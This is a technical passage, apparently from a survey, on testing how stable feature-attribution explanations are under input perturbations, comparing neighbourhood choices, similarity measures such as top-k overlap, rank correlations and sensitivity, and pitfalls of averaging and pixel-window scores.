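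The main difficulty is deciding how much variation is realistic. Repeated scans of the same object can show how much noise a scanner adds. Without such measurements, a range of rotations or noise levels is as arbitrary as a limit of 8. Realistic tests also cover only the kinds of change that somebody thought to include.

### Neighbours from the dataset

Adding random noise to tables of personal data can create records that no real person would have, such as one for an applicant with 2.3 children. Sarpong and Commey point out that a model is extrapolating on such records, because its training data contained nothing like them. A change in the explanation for one of these records may therefore be weak evidence of how the model treats actual applicants.

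One remedy is to compare explanations of real examples. An older sensitivity measure, which Kiourti and colleagues use for comparison, takes the training examples within a given distance of the input that have the same predicted class, and finds the largest difference between their attributions and the input's. This works only where the data are dense. Photographs of two different dogs differ by much more than 8 at many pixels, so a small radius around one will usually contain no other photograph.

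Vascotto and colleagues construct new records between real ones instead. They divide a validation set into clusters and represent each cluster by its medoid, the real record closest to the middle. To perturb an applicant, their algorithm finds the applicant's cluster, takes the five medoids nearest to that cluster's own, and picks one of them, $m$, at random. It then moves the numerical features a small part of the way towards $m$:

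$$\tilde{x} = (1 - a)\,x + a\,m$$

The fraction $a$ is random and averages 0.05 by default. If an applicant earns 40,000 and has 10,000 in savings, and the medoid earns 60,000 and has 30,000, a typical copy has 41,000 and 11,000. Features without a numerical order, such as occupation, have a 95% chance of keeping their value and otherwise take the medoid's. The algorithm discards copies whose label has changed. Vascotto and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 95% of copies on average. They measured robustness as the average rank correlation between the original explanation and those of the copies.

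*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls the choice of neighbours "highly influential" and states that neighbours that follow the data give higher robustness scores than random ones. Random noise may exaggerate the problem by testing impossible records. The test that follows the data may also be easier, because it moves features together in the way they usually move. In the loan example, the copy at (0.5195, 0.50) did not reveal the switch that a small drop in the first feature would cause, and a real applicant could easily have that lower figure.

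Rare cases need particular care. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025) applies the method to frost prediction and recommends at least 100 copies of each input. If the data contain few frost days, the medoids nearest to a frost day may mostly represent days without frost. Copies of the frost day would then move towards the other class, so the copies would be least suitable for testing explanations of rare events, which are often the explanations that matter most.

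### Changing words in a text

Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so a tester has to replace, delete or reorder them and then decide whether the new text still counts as nearby.

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts the worst-case search to words. Its algorithm, ExplainFooler, first removes each word in turn to measure how much the prediction depends on it. Then, starting with the most important word, it tries up to 50 close synonyms for each word and keeps the swap that changes the explanation most. Each swap must preserve the label and the part of speech, and a separate language model checks that the sentence's meaning stays close to the original. The algorithm skips common function words, changes no word twice and stops once it has changed half of the words.

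When integrated gradients was used to explain DistilBERT, a small language model, on short film reviews, changing up to 10% of the words lowered the average rank correlation to 0.65, and changing 40 to 50% lowered it to 0.31. Choosing at random among the permitted swaps gave 0.80 and 0.47, so much of the drop comes from changing words at all, and the search adds to it. The explanations of a larger model, RoBERTa, changed by a similar amount at first, reaching 0.64, although its average confidence stayed at 0.98 through four swaps. LIME's explanations were also fragile, but the figures for LIME probably include some of its own sampling noise.

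Whether these texts are close to the originals is debatable. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick" after three swaps, and the model's confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57. "Tedious" and "exasperating" differ slightly in meaning, so some change in the explanation is reasonable. The texts also became less natural. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, rose from about 131 for the original reviews to about 287 for the texts chosen to attack DistilBERT.

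Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore include the size of the perturbation in the score:

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}}\ \frac{d\big(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)}$$

The numerator is the change in the attribution $A$, and the denominator is the distance between the texts $s$ and $\tilde{s}$, measured as a change in meaning or an increase in perplexity. A high $k$ means that a small change to the text has a large effect on the explanation. The search takes replacement words from a language model that fills in blanks, so the words fit the context. For "press the delete key", an earlier search produced "newspaper the delete key", and the correlation between the two explanations was 0.6. The new search produced "hit the delete key", with a correlation of −0.05. A tester who used only the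 earlier search would have considered this explanation fairly stable.

For most of the models, attribution methods and datasets tested, the new search raised the overall estimate of $k$ by 30 to 50% when distance was measured by meaning, and by 50 to 150% when it was measured by perplexity. Even this search is far from complete, because 15 candidates for each of 15 words in a 100-word text give more than $4 \times 10^{17}$ combinations.

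#### Tests on newer language models

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested ordinary edits instead of attacks. They compared two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, with four Qwen and Llama decoders, the type of model behind chatbots. The encoders have about 0.1 billion parameters each, and the decoders have 7 to 70 billion. The explanation scores each word by how much removing it lowers the predicted label's probability. The flip rate is the share of texts whose top-scored word changes after an edit. The researchers ran 64,800 comparisons on news articles and film reviews.

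| Edit | Flip rate, encoders | Flip rate, decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 83% | 20% |
| Shuffling nearby words | 69% | 22% |
| Synonyms, or translation into German and back | about 3% | about 2% |

The kind of edit matters more here than the kind of model. A tester who tried only synonyms would have found both groups very stable. Changed labels do not explain the difference between the groups, because BERT's average flip rate was 47% both overall and among texts that kept their label. Zhang and colleagues, who work at the business software company Workday, report that auditors had objected to encoder explanations in the company's applications because correcting a typing error changed the stated reason for a risk flag.

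The comparison between encoders and decoders is less certain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their decoders are also far larger, so size could explain the result. Their flip rate compares the positions of the top words, so deleting an earlier word can count as a flip even if the same word stays on top. They also break ties in favour of the leftmost word. If a decoder is almost certain of its answer whichever word is missing, every word would score near zero, and the explanation could look stable for that reason alone.

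*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) describes a smaller test that only adds one token to the end of a prompt. The score is the number of words that were essential both before and after the change, divided by the number that were essential in either case. It was 0.62 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. Ten prompts per model are too few for a reliable ranking, and all three models are now old, but the low scores suggest that even a trivial edit can change a large model's explanation.

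### Inputs that get a similar score

All these tests require the label to stay the same, but the score behind the label can still change a great deal. Kiourti and colleagues argue that a network which gives two pictures very different scores does not treat them as similar, however alike they look. A test that expects the same explanation for both then blames the attribution method for a weakness of the network. They count an input $\tilde{x}$ as similar to $x$ only if both the pictures and the scores are close:

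$$|f(x) - f(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 \le \rho$$

Here $f$ is the class score, as before. The Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR) measure is the average L2 distance between the attribution of $x$ and the attributions of similar inputs. Lower values mean more stable explanations.

One method finds nearby inputs by training a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two competing networks. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real pictures. The real pictures are about 1,500 copies of the image under test, so the generator learns to produce close variants of it. Extra terms in the training objective control the score and preserve the label. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

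The experiments compared OSR with the older sensitivity measure on eight attribution methods, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and chest X-rays of healthy patients and patients with COVID-19 or pneumonia. Each dataset had one properly trained network and one whose training was stopped after one or two passes through the data. Their accuracies were 99% and 69% on the digits, 84% and 57% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on the X-rays. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for the good and the bad network on all three datasets, but the older measure did not. On CIFAR-10, the older measure ranked integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the bad one. On the X-rays, it moved guided backpropagation from third place to last.

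The constant ranking fits the claim that OSR measures the attribution method separately from the network, but it is weak evidence, because a measure that always ranked the methods alphabetically would also give a constant ranking. The networks were also fairly simple by current standards, and stopping training early produces only one kind of bad network. A hospital may worry more about an accurate network that relies on scanner markings.

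The definition is also looser in practice than it appears. Kiourti and colleagues set $\delta$ to 5, and if the other class scores stay fixed, a drop of 5 can reduce the predicted probability from 99.9% to about 87%. They chose a high value to include as many similar images as possible. Their printed formula for controlling the score penalizes the generator less as the drop approaches 5, and not at all beyond it, so it pushes the generator away from images with nearly identical scores. The training also does not enforce the limit $\rho$ on the distance between pictures. Kiourti and colleagues rely on the copies to keep the generated images close, and note that image quality falls as the scores move apart.

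Requiring similar scores does not remove the problem that Ghorbani and colleagues found. Their attacks barely changed the network's confidence, so many of their perturbed images would probably count as similar under the new definition. But OSR is an average, so such images would hardly affect it if they are rare.

Separating the method from the network helps a researcher choose between attribution methods, but an auditor also needs to report a fragile network. A report can include both kinds of result. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, measures stability under Gaussian noise and uses a separate output-side measure. Using the GAN for an audit would also be slow, because auditing 1,000 chest X-rays would mean training 1,000 generators, which would take about 50 hours. Sarpong and Commey add that the validity of any such generator needs checking, so the auditor would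 have to check one for every image.

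## How two explanations are compared

After perturbing the input, the tester has two lists of scores and must summarise the difference between them in one number. The choice of measure can change the verdict as much as the choice of neighbours can. For example, a model might have six features, A to F, and give the same label before and after the perturbation, with each list of scores adding up to 1.

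| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Score after | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Rank before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank after | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Feature A's score has halved and is now lower than B's. If these scores were used to explain a loan refusal, the applicant would now receive a different main reason. Yet the two explanations are similar by most of the usual measures. In the formulas below, $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$ before the perturbation, $b_i$ is its score afterwards, and $d$ is the number of features.

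### Overlap among the top features

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that are still among the $k$ highest afterwards:

$$\frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{k}$$

Here $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored features. The result lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the top-1 overlap is 0, the top-2 overlap is 1 because A and B have only changed places, and the top-3 overlap is 2/3 because D has replaced C. The measure ignores the order within the top group and everything outside it. A lender that gives each applicant one reason should therefore use $k = 1$, since the top-2 overlap is 1 here even though the top reason has changed.

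If two unrelated attributions each cover $d$ features, they share about $k/d$ of their top $k$ by chance. For the top 1,000 positions of a 224 × 224 heatmap, that is about 2%. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, also use the top 1,000, but their CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so the overlap expected by chance is about 33%. Under attack, the attributions for their ordinarily trained network kept 47% of their top 1,000 features, which is much closer to chance than 47% would be for a large image.

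Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, divides by the number of features that are in either set:

$$\frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

This ratio also runs from 0 to 1. For the top-3 sets it is 2/4 = 0.50, lower than the overlap of 2/3 for the same change. The gSMILE test of language models used it to compare sets of essential words. With heatmaps, testers often define $S$ and $S'$ as the areas above a brightness threshold, so the two areas can differ in size. With a threshold of 0.14, the example has three features above it before the change and four after, and the ratio rises to 3/4. The ratio ignores how far each feature is above or below the threshold.

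Sampling noise also limits which values of $k$ make sense. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method many times on the same input and estimate the distribution $p_i$ of each feature's score. They then apply intersection over union to pairs of distributions:

$$d(p_i, p_j) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p_i, p_j)}{\int \max(p_i, p_j)}$$

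The distance is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable for the largest $k$ such that every two of the top $k$ features are at least a chosen distance apart. Suppose each score in the example varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. After the perturbation, C and D differ by 0.01, which gives a distance of 0.55 if the noise is normal. A new run would reverse their order about a quarter of the time. Noise alone might therefore explain a changed top-3 list, but the switch between A and B is far larger than the noise.

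Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets. For a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), SHAP had a higher $k$ than LIME for every input in two datasets, because its scores barely varied between runs. On a heart disease dataset, LIME's $k$ was at least as high as SHAP's for 36% of the inputs. A tester can use repeated runs like these to set an upper limit on $k$ before perturbing anything.

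### Rank correlation

Rank correlations use the order of all the features. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the two standard formulas. Spearman's rho compares each feature's rank before, $R_i$, with its rank after, $R'_i$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - R'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

All six features have moved by one place, so the sum is 6 and $\rho = 1 - 36/210 = 0.83$. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of features instead. If $C$ pairs have the same order in both lists and $D$ pairs have opposite orders, then

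$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Three of the 15 pairs have reversed (A and B, C and D, E and F), so $\tau = (12 - 3)/15 = 0.60$. Both measures run from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical orders, and unrelated orders score about 0. The formulas assume no ties. Statistical software corrects for ties, which matters for heatmaps with many zeros.

Spearman's rho squares the differences in rank, so one long move lowers it more than several short ones. If A had dropped to fourth place and B, C and D had each moved up one, three pairs would again have reversed and $\tau$ would still be 0.60, but $\rho$ would fall to 0.66. Mikriukov and colleagues use Kendall's tau for individual explanations because it responds more to local swaps.

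Neither measure uses the size of the scores, so a swap between the two least important features counts as much as one between the two most important. If the tester ranks features by absolute score, as Mikriukov and colleagues do, the comparison also ignores the sign. A feature can then keep its rank even if it changes from the strongest reason for approving a loan to the strongest reason against it.

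Some papers report Kendall's result as the share of pairs in the same order, which is 12/15 = 0.80 here. A share $p$ corresponds to $\tau = 2p - 1$, so unrelated orders have a $\tau$ of 0 but a share of 0.5. Wang and Kong call Kendall's $\tau$ a "proportion of order alignment", although their formula is the usual one. Comparing figures from two papers therefore requires checking the formula each one uses.

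### Distance and direction

The L2 distance between two attributions is the same straight-line distance that measures the size of a perturbation:

$$\|a - b\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

The L2 distance is 0 for identical lists of scores and has no upper limit in general. For non-negative scores that add up to 1, the largest possible value is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the example's distance of 0.24 looks small. The distance grows in proportion to the scores, so if one method's scores are ten times as large as another's, its distances will be too. This is why Ghorbani and colleagues rescaled their maps. The L2 distance also doesn't show whether a change has altered the order of the scores.

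Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in $d$-dimensional space:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, or from 0 to 1 if no score is negative, and is 0.88 in the example. Doubling every score in an explanation doesn't change the similarity. The largest scores dominate the sum, so cosine similarity can stay high even when the small scores are completely reshuffled.

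### Structural similarity of heatmaps

Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. Software slides a small window over both heatmaps, computes the following value at each position, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. Mikriukov and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but a negative covariance can bring the score below 0. If the six features formed a heatmap that fitted into one window, and the constants were negligible, the SSIM would be 0.63. SSIM doesn't depend on what the highlighted area shows, so moving the highlight from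 a tumour to nearby tissue can lower the score by the same amount as moving it between two parts of the tumour.

The next table adds two simpler changes to the example, in which only one pair of features exchanges scores.

| Measure | Range | Full example | Only A and B swap | Only E and F swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
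| Intersection over union, top 3 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman's rho | −1 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Kendall's tau | −1 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cosine similarity | −1 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| SSIM, one window | −1 to 1 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| L2 distance (lower is better) | 0 upwards | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Only top-1 overlap scores the change of main reason as a complete failure. The rank correlations give the two swaps the same score, although the first changes what the applicant is told and the second hardly matters. None of the measures in the table considers how close together two pixels are, but other measures do.

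The measures can also disagree about which model is more robust. Wang and Kong attacked several specially trained networks on CIFAR-10. One network kept slightly more of its top 1,000 features than another (72% versus 70%), but its rank correlation was clearly lower (a Kendall's tau of 0.55 versus 0.69).

### A smooth stand-in for Kendall's tau

Many papers on robust explanations report Kendall's tau. Like top-k overlap, it changes in jumps, so neither an attacker nor a developer can optimise it directly. In the example, raising D's new score from 0.18 to 0.19 leaves tau at 0.60, but tau drops to 0.47 once D passes A at 0.20. Researchers therefore optimise a differentiable measure and assume that tau will change with it.

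Wang and Kong argue that distances are poor substitutes for tau. They show three perturbed attributions that have the same L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) from the original but very different values of tau. The L2 distance has the same weakness. Suppose the scores had instead changed to 0.61, 0.16, 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03. This list is also exactly 0.24 from the original, but the order is unchanged, so tau is 1. Cosine similarity does differ, at 0.94 for the new list and 0.88 for the first changed list.

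Their theorem states when this should happen. Let $Y$ be the original attribution, treated as a random list of positive scores, and let $X$ and $X'$ be two perturbed attributions without negative scores. Suppose that a series of steps turns $X$ into $X'$, that each step either swaps two scores or shrinks one, and that no step raises the cosine similarity to $Y$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau(X, Y)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\tau(X', Y)]$$

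where the average is over all $Y$ that satisfy the cosine condition. In other words, the attribution at the smaller angle has, on average, at least as high a Kendall correlation. In a simulation, Wang and Kong compared one fixed list of 10,000 numbers with 1,000 random lists and found that the two measures rose together.

The theorem compares averages, so individual cases can go the other way. If the perturbation had left A and B alone and reversed the scores of C, D, E and F, cosine similarity would have been 0.95, higher than in the main example, but tau would have been only 0.20. A developer can reasonably use cosine similarity in training or in proofs of stability, but should still compute tau on the finished model.

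The earlier *FAR* paper by Ivankay and colleagues used Pearson's correlation as the stand-in. Pearson's correlation is cosine similarity calculated after subtracting each list's average from its scores. Wang and Kong object that it becomes erratic when all the scores are nearly equal. For example, the lists (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 but a Pearson correlation of −0.5.

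### Measures for a whole neighbourhood

All the measures so far compare one pair of attributions. To describe an input's whole neighbourhood, a tester has to combine many pairs.

#### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the attribution $\phi$ by the change in the input and take the largest ratio within a radius $\epsilon$:

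$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

If the perturbation in the six-feature example had an L2 size of 0.05, this pair would contribute a ratio of 0.24/0.05 = 4.8. The estimate is 0 at best and has no upper limit. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that no single value is ideal, and they use the estimate only to compare methods. Multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies the ratio by ten, so a ratio of 1 has no special meaning, although *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, discussed below, describes a ratio close to 1 as desirable.

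The search for the largest ratio of change in explanation to distance between inputs used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each input to try from the results so far. The search was limited to 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Methods that alter the input, LIME above all, were generally less stable than gradient methods, even though the shorter search for LIME and SHAP was less likely to find large ratios. Part of LIME's result may be sampling noise, since its explanations of the same input vary between runs, and dividing even a small difference by a tiny distance gives a large ratio.

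The COMPAS data are categorical, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over real records from a test set of about 600 people that fall within the radius.

#### Maximum and average sensitivity

Maximum sensitivity leaves out the division. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for a radius $r$ as

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|$$

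Max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by at most $r$, is at most $r$ times the largest Lipschitz ratio within the same radius. It stays finite whenever the explanation's scores are bounded, whereas the ratio can grow without limit for gradients of ReLU networks.

When a lender scores applicants by the larger of two features, the gradient switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, as soon as the second feature is larger. For an applicant at (0.51, 0.50), the switch is 0.007 away, and the ratio of the change in gradient to the change in input reaches 200. For an applicant at (0.501, 0.500), it reaches 2,000, and it keeps growing as the two features approach equality. Maximum sensitivity is 1.41 for both applicants if the radius includes the switch, so it is easier to estimate than the ratio but does not indicate how close the switch is.

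Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define both measures over points in the dataset that lie within the radius and have the same prediction. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, average over small random perturbations $\varepsilon$ instead:

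$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\|\phi(x) - \phi(x + \varepsilon)\|\big]$$

Two papers can therefore report average sensitivity for different sets of neighbours, one with a condition on the prediction and one without.

Comparing methods by maximum sensitivity instead of average sensitivity can reverse which one ranks as more robust. Decker and colleagues tested two methods that add noise to the input many times. SmoothGrad averages the resulting gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. On the image network MobileNetV2, VarGrad's maps changed less than SmoothGrad's on average (0.75 against 0.86), but their largest change among the sampled perturbations was greater (1.18 against 0.99). The same reversal occurred on three of the other four networks.

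Both versions normally use the L2 distance, which doesn't show whether the order of the features has changed. Yeh and colleagues report that SmoothGrad roughly halved the maximum sensitivity of gradient maps on ImageNet, from 1.16 to 0.59. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, attacked smoothed integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 and measured Kendall's tau. Smoothing raised tau from 0.17 to 0.38 for an ordinary network, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.45 for one trained to have stable attributions. Wang and Kong attribute the difference from Yeh and colleagues' result to the L2 distance. The two papers also used different networks and perturbations, so the measure may be only part of the reason.

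#### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that dividing by the change in the input takes no account of what the model does. In their toy example, a small network gives every perturbed copy the same label as the original, but the hidden layer represents some copies much like members of the other class. An explanation of such a copy ought to change. They propose three measures, each of which uses the worst case among copies with the same label. The first, relative input stability, is

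$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x - x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The divisions inside the norms are done feature by feature, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ keeps the denominator above zero. Relative representation stability replaces the inputs in the denominator with the network's internal representations of them. Relative output stability divides by $\|h(x) - h(x')\|_p$, the change in the raw class scores. Despite their names, all three measure instability, so lower values are better. None has an upper limit.

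With the L2 norm, the numerator in the six-feature example is 1.20. If the class scores have moved by only 0.01, relative output stability is about 120, as it might be in an explanation attack. If they have moved by 2, it is 0.6, and the change in explanation counts for little under this measure because the model's output has changed as well. An auditor may still object to the new explanation, since the applicant gets the same decision.

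Percentage changes make methods with different score scales comparable, but they give small scores a lot of influence. D's rise of 80% counts for more in the numerator than A's fall of 50%, although A lost more than twice as much as D gained. A pixel whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.021 has changed by 2,000% and would outweigh all the others. The formula also fails if an original score is zero, because the numerator divides by that score and $\epsilon_{\min}$ protects only the denominator.

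Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on German credit records, COMPAS and a census dataset, with 100 test points per dataset and 50 perturbed copies of each point. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on relative representation stability and relative output stability, by 12.7% on average. Median relative input stability was lower than the medians of those two measures for every method, but the three measures have denominators on different scales, so this does not show that explanations are more stable with respect to inputs.

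### Why an average over test images can mislead

Papers usually report one mean over hundreds of test images. Suppose that 95 out of 100 images keep 90% of their top features and the other five keep 5%. The mean is about 86%, the same as if every image had kept about 86%. The median, which Agarwal and colleagues report, would be 90% and would not reflect the five failures. If the images are patient scans, nobody should rely on the explanations for those five patients.

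Averaging over attacks also hides the most damaging one. Wang and Kong attack each image five times and report the mean. If four attacks leave an overlap of 0.8 and the fifth leaves 0.2, the mean is 0.68, but an attacker needs only the fifth. Taking the worst attack for each image, then reporting the lowest 5% of images alongside the mean, would show both the damage a single attack can do and the images whose explanations are least robust.

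Unstable explanations also tend to be more common for some kinds of input. Mikriukov and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from seeing too few similar examples. In a random forest, for instance, they estimated it from how much the trees disagree. Across four tabular datasets, explanations were somewhat less stable at medium uncertainty than at low uncertainty, and far less stable at high uncertainty. A hospital's mean could therefore look good because most patients are typical, even if the explanations for patients with rare conditions are unstable. Reporting stability separately for each level of uncertainty would reveal this with little extra work.

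### Software

Two open-source toolkits cover most of the neighbourhood measures. *Quantus* is a Python package for evaluating explanations of neural networks. Its *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists eight robustness measures, including the local Lipschitz estimate, maximum and average sensitivity, and all three versions of relative stability. *OpenXAI* (2022) combines evaluation measures with ready-made datasets, explanation methods and public leaderboards. A smaller library, BEExAI, uses maximum sensitivity instead of the Lipschitz estimate because the Lipschitz estimate can be unbounded for neural networks.

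Quantus has a measure called Top-K Intersection, but lists it under localisation because it compares a heatmap with a region that a person has marked as correct, rather than with another heatmap. Computing top-k overlap between two heatmaps takes only a few lines of code, and the scientific library SciPy, which Mikriukov and colleagues used, computes Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. The Quantus versions of the sensitivity measures are approximations based on random sampling, according to PyPI, the Python package index. Their results depend on the radius and the number of samples, so a figure for maximum sensitivity means little unless the tester reports both.

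## What overlap and rank scores miss

Top-k overlap and rank correlation compare two heatmaps position by position. They don't account for how far a highlight has moved or whether features that swapped ranks had almost equal scores, so an explanation can look much less stable than it is. A distance such as L2 can instead stay small while the main reason for a decision changes.

### A shift of one pixel

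Suppose a heatmap marks the edge of a tumour with a vertical line, one pixel wide and 40 pixels long, and a perturbation moves the line one pixel to the right. The map would look the same to a doctor, but the top-40 overlap would fall from 1 to 0. If the map had highlighted a solid square of 32 × 32 pixels, the same shift would have left the overlap at 97%. Thin or speckled maps, such as those from simple gradients and integrated gradients, therefore lose far more overlap from small shifts than smooth maps do.

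This helps explain why random noise displaced so many top pixels in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments but left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. According to their appendix, the noise mainly disturbed small local pockets. Of their three measures, the shift in the centre of mass, which depends on position, best matched how different the maps looked. This measure can also miss changes, because a highlight that splits in two and moves to opposite edges of the picture can keep the same centre.

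Mikriukov and colleagues use rank correlations for tables and structural similarity for images, because images are spatial. But structural similarity also compares the same place in both maps, so moving a thin line by one pixel lowers the score.

### A window around each pixel

Kamath and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024, count a pixel as kept if it has moved only slightly. Let $S$ be the top $k$ pixels of the original map and $T$ the top $k$ pixels after the perturbation. $N_w(S)$ is the set of all pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of some pixel in $S$, so each pixel in $S$ stands for a block of $(2w+1) \times (2w+1)$ pixels. There are two versions of the score:

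$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

The precision version is the share of old top pixels with a new one nearby, and the recall version is the share of new top pixels with an old one nearby. With $w = 0$, both equal the ordinary overlap.

Precision and recall can differ a lot. If the original map highlights a tumour and a rib equally and the new map highlights only the tumour, almost every new top pixel lies near an old one, so recall is close to 1. Precision is only about 0.5, because the old top pixels on the rib have no new ones nearby.

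In one example, Kamath and colleagues attacked a photograph of a flower and compared its integrated gradients before and after. The plain overlap among the top 1,000 pixels was 0.14. With a window of two pixels in each direction (a 5 × 5 block), the precision version of the score rose to 0.62, but the recall version rose only to 0.40.

For rank correlations, they replace each pixel's score with the average score in its window and then compute Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau as usual. A one-pixel window raised both correlations on all four datasets in that comparison.

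They also change how the top pixels are chosen, because the highest scores often cluster in one small region even when an image has several important parts. Their algorithm picks the highest-scored pixel, excludes the other pixels in the window around it, and repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has $k$ spread-out pixels. It then applies the window-based scores to these pixels.

For integrated gradients on ImageNet photographs, with random noise and an ordinarily trained ResNet50 network, the average overlap was 0.26. A three-pixel window raised it to 0.71 (recall version), and adding the spread-out pixels raised it to 0.84. Kamath and colleagues conclude that attributions appear fragile because the measures are fragile.

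### How much of the improvement is chance

Kamath and colleagues prove that widening the window never lowers the score, because every pixel that counts as a match with a small window also counts with a larger one. An increase is therefore not evidence by itself that the maps are similar. The score has to be compared with the score two unrelated maps would get.

For the top 1,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 heatmap, the plain overlap expected by chance is only about 2%. With a three-pixel window, each original pixel stands for a block of 7 × 7, or 49 pixels. If the new top pixels fall anywhere with equal probability, the expected recall is the share of the image that the 1,000 blocks cover. That share depends on where the pixels lie:

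| Position of the 1,000 original pixels | Recall expected by chance |
|---|---|
| One compact clump | about 3% |
| Scattered at random | about 62% |
| Spread out by the algorithm, as tightly as it allows | about 33% |
| Spread out so that no blocks overlap | about 98% |

The last two rows differ because the algorithm keeps the chosen pixels at least four rows or columns apart, while the blocks are seven pixels wide and can overlap. The paper's ImageNet images measure 227 × 227 pixels, which barely changes the figures. Unrelated maps could therefore reach the average of 0.84 for spread-out pixels. The flower photographs measure only 128 × 128 pixels, and 1,000 blocks of 5 × 5 contain more pixels than the whole image, so the attacked flower's score of 0.95 with spread-out pixels and a two-pixel window is weak evidence of stability.

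The paper's results for another network, SqueezeNet, show which part of the repair is useful. They again concern integrated gradients on ImageNet, with a three-pixel window and the recall version:

| Perturbation | Plain overlap | Window | Window and spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Centre-of-mass attack | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

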